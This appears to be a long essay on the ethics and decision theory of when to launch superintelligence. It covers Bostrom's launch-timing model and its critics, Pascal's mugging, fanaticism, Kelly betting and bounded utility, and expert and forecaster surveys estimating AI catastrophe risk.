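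The best policy is to launch sooner if the system passes a test and later if it fails. In one scenario where the system already exists, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about five and lowers the average launch risk from 23% to 21%. In another, where safety improves somewhat faster after the first 16 months, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average launch risk from 15% to 17%. Expected utility rises by less than 4% in both cases.

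Even these crude tests help, but only if the people in charge act on the results. Bostrom makes the same point, which applies especially to companies racing each other.

### Whose lives are at stake

The best launch date also differs among people alive today. A healthy 20-year-old can wait decades for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old can't. People who are poor or ill have less to lose if the launch fails and more to gain if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, as *prioritarian* ethics does, would therefore favour an earlier launch.

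Bostrom considers an exception, the "full cup" view, on which dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. A long life after the launch is then worth less, and the young have more to lose from an early launch because they haven't yet had their 70 years, so the best launch date is significantly later. Bostrom rejects the view because he thinks people undervalue extra years of old age by picturing them as years of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might prevent. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

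Including people who don't exist yet makes a much bigger difference. Bostrom credits an earlier and simpler timing model to Binder (2021), whose *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* weighs the danger of launching superintelligence against the danger that something else destroys humanity first. The aim is for humanity to survive, and it doesn't matter which individuals live to see the launch. If the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is μ, and a successful launch ends that risk, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to

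p* = μ / (μ + r).

This is the same as Bostrom's threshold, except that the extinction rate of the species replaces the death rate of individuals and nothing threatens humanity after a successful launch. But species die out far less often than people do. If μ is 0.1% a year and safety progress is 10% a year, the threshold is just under 1%, compared with 19% in Bostrom's model. The waits change accordingly:

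| Starting risk | Wait when only existing people's years count | Wait when humanity's survival counts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 38 years |

The planners in the two columns both maximise an expected value, and they agree about how dangerous the AI is and how quickly it is getting safer. At a 5% risk, one launches today and the other waits 16 years, because they disagree about how much is lost by waiting. The second planner's answer also depends on the background danger, μ. If μ is 1% a year, the threshold for launching at once is about 9%, so this planner launches immediately at a 5% risk.

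Bostrom (2003) had made the impersonal case himself in *Astronomical Waste*. He concluded that standard utilitarians should make advanced technology as safe as possible rather than develop it as fast as possible. He reached this conclusion despite a seemingly powerful argument for speed: the technology could support an enormous number of happy people across the reachable universe, and every year of delay means that some of those lives never happen.

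Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years uses up only 1% of a billion-year future, while extinction loses all of it. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By this reasoning, someone who starts with a 50% risk and can reduce it by 10% a year would wait about 170 years, until the launch risk is around one in a hundred million. In practice, other threats to humanity would justify launching much sooner, as Binder's model allows.

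Bostrom does not retract this argument in the 2026 paper. He had already written in 2003 that utilitarians with a person-affecting view should accept a modified version of his conclusion. When introducing the newer paper, he says he had planned to include an impersonal analysis but left it for future work that "might never get done".

Many people's views lie somewhere between these two. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, reran Bostrom's basic model for people who would sacrifice 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% safety progress, the purely self-interested choice is to wait eight months, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,120 years. Giving up a tenth of that leaves 1,008 years and allows a wait of 11 years. The launch risk then falls to about 6%, but about a quarter of the people alive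 today die before the launch. In every scenario in Bostrom's basic table, the same sacrifice delayed the launch by at least four years.

The change is so large because launching a few years after the best date barely lowers life expectancy. In the same example, waiting four years instead of eight months lowers life expectancy by about 1.5% and cuts the launch risk from 19% to 13%. A planner who cares even slightly about whether humanity continues would probably choose the longer wait. So the basic model gives only weak support for hurrying, even for people who care mainly about those alive today.

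### Preferences and consent

Several critics object that people care about more than how long and how well they live. In a comment on Bostrom's LessWrong post, Jan Kulveit pointed out that people also want their children to be happy, want the world not to end, and want to live in a world they understand. A person-affecting view could count all these wishes, because people alive now have them, but Bostrom's model leaves them out.

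Bostrom replied that concern for one's children does favour waiting, but concern for one's parents favours hurrying. He thought AI could make the world easier to understand, since most people already don't understand how most technology works. He said the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside. This leaves the most important part of the objection unanswered, because concern for parents may roughly offset concern for children, but no opposing wish offsets the wish that humanity should go on.

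People disagree about how strong that wish is. One commenter argued that the same reasoning would have told every earlier generation to gamble everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on future people. The commenter agreed but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive is happy. A defender of the paper cited a study by Schubert and colleagues, which found that people asked in the most straightforward way did not consider human extinction uniquely bad. But people who hold that view can still think extinction much worse than the same number of ordinary deaths. In the 10% example, even a fairly small preference of this kind can add a decade to the wait.

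Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, accepts that a successful superintelligence would probably extend life dramatically. His main complaint is that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree to such a risk before anyone takes it. He expects that most people, if asked, would reject even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, though one would be easy to run.

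Bostrom had partly answered this on LessWrong. He said that it helps to work out the pros and cons of surgery beforehand even though the patient makes the final decision, and that the same is true for AI, whoever ends up deciding. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but the surgery comparison fails here because a patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, while a launch also risks the lives of everyone who would have refused.

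### Who gets the longer life, and other ways to get it

In the model, everybody benefits if the launch succeeds. Another LessWrong commenter asked what would happen if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by only a few hours, and almost no extinction risk would be worth taking.

Less extreme inequality is a bigger problem for the method. If one person in ten gets the treatment and the rest gain nothing, the average still rises from 40 years to 176. The now-or-never formula would then justify a launch at any risk up to 77%, although nine people in ten would face that risk for no benefit. Bostrom discusses how the timing affects people of different ages and incomes, but leaves out most questions about who would receive the benefits. The risk-aversion model doesn't address this problem either, because it gives everyone who survives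 the launch the same long life.

Other commenters noted that the model includes no outcome worse than death. A small group might use a superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever, and some people would regard that as worse than dying. Giving such outcomes a negative value would lower the acceptable risk by an amount that depends on how likely they are.

People might also live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait, and he tests an extreme case in which death rates fall to 1/1,400 a year as soon as the system exists. If the system exists today and carries an 80% risk, the best pause in one scenario rises from 6.3 years to 18, or to 34 years with a discount rate of 1.5%. One reader complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, even though he models safety progress in great detail. Bostrom replied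 that progress in longevity medicine had been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and that he had no numerical estimate. In his main results, he therefore assumes that nothing else will extend life much, which makes waiting look worse than it would if he gave medicine some chance of success.

### The 97% figure and the slogan

The 97% limit drew the sharpest reaction. Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies at the launch. A commenter pointed out that, under the simplest model, it would then be acceptable to kill 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, which most people would find abhorrent. For someone who cares about the future, that might even be better than a 97% chance that everyone dies, since the survivors could have descendants.

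Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level, and it omits important factors that he adds later. He also said that deliberately killing people chosen by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected number of deaths is the same.

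The commenter accepted the correction but said the problem remained at lower risks. For example, with a starting risk of 50% and safety progress of 5% a year, the planner in the basic timing model launches at a 32% risk of killing everyone, even though a few more decades of work would bring that risk close to zero. Bostrom's distinction between killing and allowing deaths does not help much here, because launching a system with a known 32% chance of killing everyone is also an act rather than an omission.

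Kulveit and Häggström both worried about a *motte-and-bailey*, in which someone promotes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Kulveit expected other people to use the paper this way when quoting it, while Häggström accused Bostrom of setting himself up to do so. The bold claim here would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that hurrying is best for existing people on certain assumptions. Bostrom does say that his analysis implies no particular policy, and he told Kulveit that he would defend the person-affecting view only as part of a more plausible view, not as the correct one. But he also writes, without any such condition, that surgery is the appropriate comparison, and he omits the condition from his motto.

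Häggström was especially worried that the paper would encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to press ahead. Kulveit had predicted how people would quote the paper. Bostrom told him the prediction was plausible, and added that he himself had no comparative advantage in staying "on message".

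## Should a tiny chance of an enormous good decide the matter?

Bostrom's 97% limit means preferring a 3% chance of 1,400 more years to 40 more years for certain. Many people find that reckless, but expected-value reasoning would justify far worse odds for a longer life. If a successful launch gave everyone 40 million years, that reasoning would favour launching at any chance of success above one in a million.

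A chance ε of a good worth V has a higher expected value than a certain good worth v whenever V is greater than v/ε. If value has no upper limit, some V is large enough however small ε is. An outcome that almost certainly won't happen can then decide the calculation, even though someone judging the likely outcome directly would ignore it.

### Pascal's mugging

Eliezer Yudkowsky posed the problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. 3↑3 is 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger still.

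The natural response is that the stranger's story is too far-fetched to take seriously. Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor, can make this precise. It gives a hypothesis a probability of roughly 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the hypothesis. Describing magic powers from outside the universe takes a long program, so the story starts with a tiny probability.

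But an enormous number can have a very short description. Suppose an extra arrow adds ten bits to the program. The probability falls by a factor of about 1,000, while the number of victims might go from 7.6 trillion to the tower with 7.6 trillion layers. The stranger can therefore always make the threat grow faster than the penalty for complexity.

Yudkowsky worried about what an AI would do with this argument. He expected people to laugh it off, "planning according to the dominant mainline probability", and assume the stranger just wants five dollars. An AI that strictly followed the calculation wouldn't do this, and tiny differences between tiny probabilities could control everything it did. Yudkowsky wouldn't have paid the stranger either, but he admitted he couldn't state the principle that made refusing right.

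Bostrom (2009) retold the story with smaller numbers in *Pascal's mugging*. An unarmed mugger offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the money in his wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. Pascal measures value in happy days, with no ceiling, no discounting and no aversion to risk. He sees a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has magic powers and will use them as promised. The offer is therefore worth 100 happy days in expectation, and Pascal hands over his wallet for an expected gain of 99. Every number is finite, so he can't blame the result on the strange mathematics of infinity.

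Earlier in the dialogue, Pascal makes a more promising reply. He thinks there is perhaps one chance in 1,000 that the mugger would come back with 100 livres, but a much lower chance that he would come back with 20,000. The philosopher Peter Baumann developed this into a general answer, that the more someone promises, the less we should trust them to deliver it. This blocks the mugging only if doubling the promise at least halves the probability that it will be kept. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem*, a post on LessWrong, objects that this makes sense for money but not for magic, because a mugger with the powers he describes could give a large gift as easily as a small one. We might still suspect that liars name bigger numbers, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if this suspicion always grew fast enough to block the mugging.

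Others say that refusing to pay is just as likely to save the victims as to kill them, so the possibilities cancel out. This works only if the two probabilities are exactly equal. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that people keep their word slightly more often than chance, and with 3↑↑↑↑3 lives at stake, even a tiny difference in probability gives paying the higher expected value.

The problem can arise without magic. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) describes a mugger who asks for a pint of beer and supports his request with plausible facts about the long-term future and the minute chance that an everyday action affects it.

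### Doubling the world or losing it

A series of bets that each look reasonable can also leave only a tiny chance of a good outcome. The economist Tyler Cowen described one such bet to Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022). The bet had a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance of making everything disappear. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing.

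Bankman-Fried had just said that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He added that the two Earths must not interact, since people from the first might have settled the second anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real. Setting those points aside, he went along with the gamble. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

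Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so the rule says to play every time:

| Rounds played | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 50 | 1 in 418 trillion | about 1,100 trillion | 2.69 |

After ten rounds the expected value is up 22%, but in 839 of 840 cases nobody is left. All of the expected value comes from the one case in which every round goes well.

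Someone who ignores tiny probabilities has no reason to stop at any particular round, because the chance of winning the next one is always 51%. Only a person who looks ahead to the whole series sees the 0.12%. Someone who thinks a second Earth would add less than about 96% as much value as the first can refuse even the first round. But a more generous offer, such as a hundred Earths for a win, would tempt that person too, unless they think there is a limit to how good any number of Earths could be.

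Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, noted that the gamble came up again when Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried for fraud. Kaplan described him as willing to flip a coin over the survival of life on Earth. Kaplan also said that the customers' money Bankman-Fried had risked was not his to use, an objection that would stand even if the bets had been good.

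### Kelly betting

Each round of Bankman-Fried's gamble puts everything at stake. In the blog post *Kelly Bets On Civilization* (2023), Scott Alexander argues that we should never bet everything, even when the odds are good, and that building AI may be such a bet.

His example is a gambler with $1,000 who can bet any amount once a day, double or nothing, on a coin toss that he guesses correctly 75% of the time. If he always stakes everything, his expected wealth grows by half each day and reaches about $640 billion after 50 days, but his chance of having any money left by then is less than one in a million. Under the *Kelly criterion*, a rule for deciding how much to stake on a favourable bet, he would stake only half his money each time (for an even-money bet with a chance p of winning, the share is 2p − 1). The most likely number of wins in 50 tosses is 38, which would then turn his $1,000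 into about $1.2 million.

Alexander thinks most technologies are excellent bets because society can recover when they go wrong. He would have accepted another Chernobyl or two in exchange for cheap nuclear power and cleaner air. A technology that could kill everyone is different because it risks everything we have. Humanity could try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with an even chance of going well, and probably end up rich after some accidents. With ten like AI at the same odds, the chance that anyone survives would be 1 in 1,024.

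The main reply is that the Kelly criterion maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, and so its long-run growth, rather than expected value. A gambler who values every dollar equally does better by his own standard if he stakes everything and accepts almost certain ruin, so the Kelly criterion can't show that he has miscalculated. It suits people who value an extra dollar less as they get richer, or who care more about doing well in nearly all cases than about the average.

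Taken literally, the criterion is also too strict. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a Kelly bettor rejects any chance of losing everything, however small the chance and however large the prize. Alexander doesn't go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination carried some minute risk of creating a deadly new pathogen, and he finds the prospect of never building AI depressing. He therefore needs another principle for deciding how much risk is too much. The criterion also works best over a long series of bets, whereas humanity may launch superintelligence only once.

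Part of the argument still holds. Someone who loses everything also loses every later opportunity, and a good expected-value calculation has to include the value of those opportunities. Bostrom's timing model partly does this by letting the planner wait for better odds. Including that value would not stop Bankman-Fried from betting, though, because the only later opportunities in his game are more rounds of the same bet.

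### Why fanaticism is hard to reject

Most people's instincts are against fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, imagines a choice between a very good future for all sentient life on Earth, lasting hundreds of millions of years, and a gamble. The gamble has a 1 in 10^100 chance of producing an even better future. Otherwise, everyone dies immediately. Hardly anyone would take the gamble, however good the better future was.

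Wilkinson doesn't trust this reaction, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These studies are good reasons to doubt our instincts about a 1% chance, but weaker reasons to doubt a preference that people keep after hearing how small 1 in 10^100 is.

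His stronger argument, which he credits to the philosopher Nick Beckstead, moves towards fanaticism in small steps:

1. Start with saving one life for certain.
2. Compare this with a 99.9999% chance of saving ten billion lives. The second option seems clearly better, since the chance of failure is only one in a million.
3. Reduce the chance of success by another millionth of itself, and increase the number of lives even more dramatically. This again looks like an improvement.
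4. Keep going. After about 21 million steps, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a billion.

If every step is an improvement, and if "better than" carries over from one step to the next, the last option is better than the first. The sequence can continue down to any probability above zero, so fanaticism follows. The argument rests only on the modest claim that a big enough increase in the prize can make up for a very slight fall in the odds, not on the assumption that people should maximise expected value.

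Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2021), showed that any theory of how to value risky prospects must take one of three unattractive options. It can be reckless, and recommend giving up any sure thing for a minute chance of something enormous. It can be timid, and at some point rule out a slightly higher risk no matter how large the gain. Or it can reject transitivity, one of the axioms behind the expected-value rule.

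The paradox does not settle which to choose. Wilkinson concedes that someone could reasonably reject one of the small steps and consider this less bad than accepting fanaticism. His case depends on further arguments that timidity has worse implications than it first appears to.

### What bounded utility costs

The timid option is to put a ceiling on utility. Suppose utility runs from 0 for extinction to a ceiling of 100, and the present course is worth 50. Then no prize can justify more than a 50% risk of extinction. Pascal can refuse to hand over his wallet, and Bankman-Fried stops betting once the value of the Earths he has is close enough to the ceiling. But the ceiling must apply to the whole outcome, whereas in Jones's model it applied only to each year of life.

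Timidity becomes harder to defend as the world gets better. If the world is at 99.9999 on this scale, a timid person would turn down a trillion more happy civilisations to avoid an extra two-in-a-million risk of losing the one they have. If utility also has a floor, another trillion miserable lives hardly count when the world is already near it.

Another problem is that decisions come to depend on events nobody can affect. If utility depends on the total value of everything that ever happens, the extra utility from saving a life today depends on how much value the world already contains, including in the distant past. Wilkinson objects that the right choice between two gambles could then depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt. Someone could avoid this by counting only future value, but the same problem would arise with distant civilisations that our choices cannot affect.

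Bounded utility may not even rule out fanatical-looking choices. Tarsney points out that small probabilities are different from small *changes* in probability. Suppose humanity has a 99% chance of a future close to the utility ceiling and a 1% chance of early extinction. Saving a life now adds almost nothing to utility if the future goes well, because the world is then nearly as good as it can be. Say it adds a billionth of the utility scale if humanity dies out. The expected utility of saving the life is then 1% of a billionth, and cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten billion is worth ten times as much. So a person with bounded utility would let someone die to reduce extinction risk by a tiny amount, even though the ceiling protects them from Pascal's mugger.

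### What ignoring small probabilities costs

If a person rounds very small probabilities down to zero, the result depends on how they divide up the risk. Crossing a road without looking carries a risk of serious injury of very roughly eight in a million. Someone who judges each crossing separately and ignores every risk below one in 100,000 would never look. If they crossed one road a day for 80 years, they would have about a one-in-five chance of serious injury. They would have to consider all the crossings together to conclude that they should look, and the threshold doesn't determine when risks should be combined.

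Nicholas Smith defends a threshold by arguing that people with limited time can't calculate every probability exactly, so decision rules must allow a margin of error around zero. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin of error. If we may ignore anything below ε, we may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and so on until we may ignore everything. Bradley Monton defends a threshold by arguing that nobody lives long enough for extreme long shots to succeed. Wilkinson grants that this has some force when people choose for themselves. In moral decisions, though, he thinks the long run includes many people's choices, so long shots can succeed for the world even if they never do for one person. Like the older argument from repeated gambles, this reply helps little when the bet is on everyone's survival.

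Tarsney has a more general argument against refusing long shots. Suppose a person will always accept a one-in-a-thousand risk of getting a much worse outcome instead of a very good one, in exchange for some guaranteed improvement. There are 1,000 equally likely states of the world, with 1,001 units of value in each. Someone offers to add one unit to every state and take 1,001 units away from the first state only. The person accepts, because the gain is certain and the loss has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of affecting them. They then accept the same offer for each of the other states in turn. After 1,000 trades, each state has gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001, so the person is certain to have 1,000 units instead of the 1,001 they were certain to have at the start.

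This person's preferences are therefore circular, which most philosophers regard as irrational. In practice, the circle may be too long to do any harm. Tarsney notes that someone who ignores only differences below one in 10^15 could have no circle shorter than 10^15 steps, and nobody will ever offer them that many trades. He still considers the objection very strong, but he doesn't conclude that fanaticism is true. He suggests that people who dislike fanaticism should leave some options unranked, so that they are not rationally required either to take the long shot or to refuse it. This avoids the paradox but gives no guidance in the cases that gave rise to it.

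### When the expected value doesn't exist

So far, the expected value has always been defined, even when the advice based on it looked absurd. Wilkinson (2022) argues in *The unexpected value of the future* that the expected value of humanity's future may be undefined.

The *Pasadena game* shows how this can happen. It pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on forever, alternating gains and losses. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. The running total approaches about 0.69 in that order, but reordering the terms can make it approach any number, and nothing in the game makes one order the right one.

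Wilkinson thinks we may face something like the Pasadena game in practice. He imagines humanity spreading into clusters of settlements so far apart that a disaster in one can't reach the others. Each cluster may die out or found new ones. If the two are equally likely, the probability that the future has total size v shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/v^1.5 when v is large. Multiplying that probability by v gives a contribution to the expected value roughly proportional to 1/v^0.5, and these contributions add up without limit. If life in the clusters may be either good or bad, the positive and negative parts of the sum are both infinite, so the total is undefined.

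If this model has even a tiny chance of being correct, the expected value of the whole future is undefined. Expected-value reasoning then can't rank any two options, even in a trivial choice.

One possible fix is to assume risk aversion. If utility grows with the fourth root of value, a future 10,000 times as large counts for only ten times as much, and the sum has an answer. However, Wilkinson finds it odd that our attitude to risk should depend on a theory about space settlement. This utility function also has no upper limit, so a model with even more extreme futures would bring the problem back.

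He prefers a repair that stays risk-neutral. It sets aside equally probable slices of the best and worst outcomes, calculates the expected value of the rest, and repeats this with ever smaller slices. This gives sensible answers about what to eat for breakfast and whether to save a life. But the repaired rule is also as fanatical as possible. If good futures are even slightly more likely than bad ones, it makes any reduction in extinction risk infinitely better than any benefit limited to the near future.

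The argument relies on giving some probability to growth that never ends, which may be physically impossible. Wilkinson replies that we don't know it is impossible, so the probability shouldn't be zero. This won't persuade someone who already ignores tiny probabilities. The problem doesn't affect Bostrom's timing model, but it threatens calculations that try to include everyone who might ever live.

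### Is AI risk a case of this?

The median answer in the survey that Jones cites is 5% or 10%, far above one in 10 quadrillion, yet people often dismiss concern about AI as a Pascal's mugging. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, another LessWrong post, criticizes the use of the term for any argument that combines a low probability with huge stakes. Yudkowsky, who thinks catastrophe very likely, refuses to argue from tiny probabilities.

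The chance that one person makes a difference can still be tiny. Suppose AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and 10,000 safety researchers could together reduce this to 9%. The average researcher then reduces the risk by one in a million. That share is small only because so many people contribute, and their joint effort has a fair chance of mattering. Wilkinson's example is very different. It involves a charity that hopes to run minds on exotic matter in the far future, which would almost certainly fail even if the whole world funded it, because the universe probably has the wrong structure.

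Voting works the same way. As Tarsney notes, a voter's candidate typically has a reasonable chance of winning anyway, and one more vote raises that chance slightly. If all the candidate's supporters stayed home because their own votes were unlikely to matter, the candidate would lose.

Societies also act on one-in-a-million risks, and hardly anyone considers this a mistake. A jet engine fails about once in 400,000 hours of flight, and such a failure very rarely causes a crash. Airlines still train every pilot to handle one, although any single training session probably has far less than a one-in-a-million chance of preventing a crash. Astronomers search for asteroids large enough to end civilisation, though the chance of an impact is perhaps one in a million per century or less.

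One reply is that these probabilities rest on much better evidence. Engineers have records of engine failures, and astronomers have counted asteroids. The researcher's one in a million comes from dividing one guess by another, and it could be wrong by a factor of thousands. Safety research could even raise the risk, if it helped companies build dangerous systems sooner. On this view, a probability of one in a trillion that is backed by good evidence can be a sounder basis for action than a much larger one that someone made up. This is the best reason for treating work on AI risk differently from aviation safety. It supports using a lower estimate of what the research achieves, but not an estimate of zero.

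Tarsney thinks that anyone who objects to giving up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous one should object just as much to giving it up to shift a substantial probability by the same tiny amount. If he is right, arguments for reducing AI risk can face the same objection even if the risk is large.

It then matters how much good must be at stake for the argument to work. A one-in-a-million reduction in the chance that eight billion people die saves 8,000 lives in expectation, without counting future generations. If the true reduction is a thousand times smaller, it still saves eight. In a 2013 argument that Tarsney quotes, Bostrom estimated that the future could hold at least 10^52 lives, and concluded that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth more than saving a billion people. Counting only people alive today, that reduction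 saves less than a billionth of one life in expectation. Bostrom's argument therefore needs an astronomical number of future lives to succeed, while the first argument, which is about the same kind of risk, does not.

A government or company deciding whether to launch a superintelligence faces the whole risk, not a millionth of it, so fanaticism becomes a problem only when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Fanaticism would lead one planner to launch at a 99.9999% risk of extinction because the remaining chance is of a vast and happy civilisation, and another to ban a nearly harmless system for ever because it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of destroying that civilisation.

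## Can the probabilities in these calculations be trusted?

Estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe range from near zero to near certainty. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, over 95% for Yudkowsky, 50% for Karnofsky, 20% for the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and 10–25% for Amodei. Many of these figures have no time limit, and they don't all refer to the same event.

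It is easy to lose track of the period a probability covers. In September 2026, Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that no data lie behind figures like this, but she also changed "the next decade" to "by 2030", which is less than half as long.

### What happens when forecasters argue it out

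The most careful attempt to collect such estimates began in 2022 with the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. According to Hadshar, 169 people made forecasts from June to October, in four stages of individual work and discussion. About half were experts on particular risks. The rest were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events.

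In *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023), the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%. Participants earned money for persuasive arguments as well as good forecasts, yet few changed their minds.

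The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more determined attempt to close the gap, in which 22 people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, the sceptics put it at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might change their minds, but they expected one of the best to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

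The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such outcomes could happen.

How much the gap matters depends on the other inputs. A risk of 0.12% is below all twelve of the cutoffs that Jones calculated for a single gamble on AI. A risk of 20% is below eight of them. So the two groups would disagree about the gamble in only four cases, those where γ is 2 or 3 and AI doesn't lengthen lives. (Jones's gamble is about immediate extinction, so the match is rough.)

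### The newest expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it says regularly surveys more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. In May and June 2026, it asked the panel about AI catastrophes under two scenarios for 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

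The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts' estimates that AI causes more than 10% of humanity to die within five years:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Even the rapid-progress figure for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022 without assuming rapid progress. The two groups were different people, and many of the AI experts in 2022 specialised in risk, so the difference isn't good evidence that experts have become less worried. Both table entries and the tournament figure also include disasters that fall far short of extinction, since one that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors.

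Experts and superforecasters agreed more about smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage in a single event by 2050, the median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public gave 35%. Superforecasters are evidently worried about AI too, but many of them doubt that such an accident would grow into a global catastrophe. Some panellists expected early disasters to prompt safeguards before anything worse happened.

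A median also leaves out a lot of doubt. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found at the panel's launch that about half the variation in expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

### What AI researchers say

The 5% and 10% medians that Jones cites come from a much larger group. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Some were asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

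The choice between median and mean matters in an expected-value calculation. With γ at 2 and no gain in lifespan, Jones's cutoffs are 4.9% and 7.1%. The median is close to both, and the mean is far above them. A planner who thought each researcher equally likely to be right should use the mean, because calculating the expected value for each researcher's probability and averaging the results gives the same answer as using the average probability. But a minority who are nearly certain of disaster can raise the mean a lot, so using it requires taking them as seriously as everyone else.

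People who fear AI may have been more likely to answer the survey. AI Impacts, which ran it, gives good reasons in its *FAQ* to think this isn't what produced the 5% median. The invitation didn't mention risk, about 15% of the people contacted took part, and 95% of those who started reached the end. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%, which is reassuring about bias but less so about whether the answers reflect expertise.

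The AI researchers may not have meant 5% literally. Someone unused to probabilities might write 5% to mean "very unlikely", when 0.01% would be closer to what they believe. Karger and colleagues found evidence of this among the public. When people were asked for odds and shown examples of rare events, the median estimates of extinction risk fell by several orders of magnitude. It isn't clear that AI researchers would respond the same way, but an error of that size would outweigh most of the other uncertainties in Jones's model.

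Some researchers object to the survey's questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich complained that some questions assume AI will eventually be able to do every possible task. Tim van Erven, who took part and regretted it, said the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen.

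Asking researchers a different question can also give a very different impression. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. Existential risk did not dominate the answers. The two surveys don't contradict each other, because someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they can already see.

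More recently, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This policy preference depends on their values and on what they think a slowdown would achieve, as well as on how likely they think disaster is.

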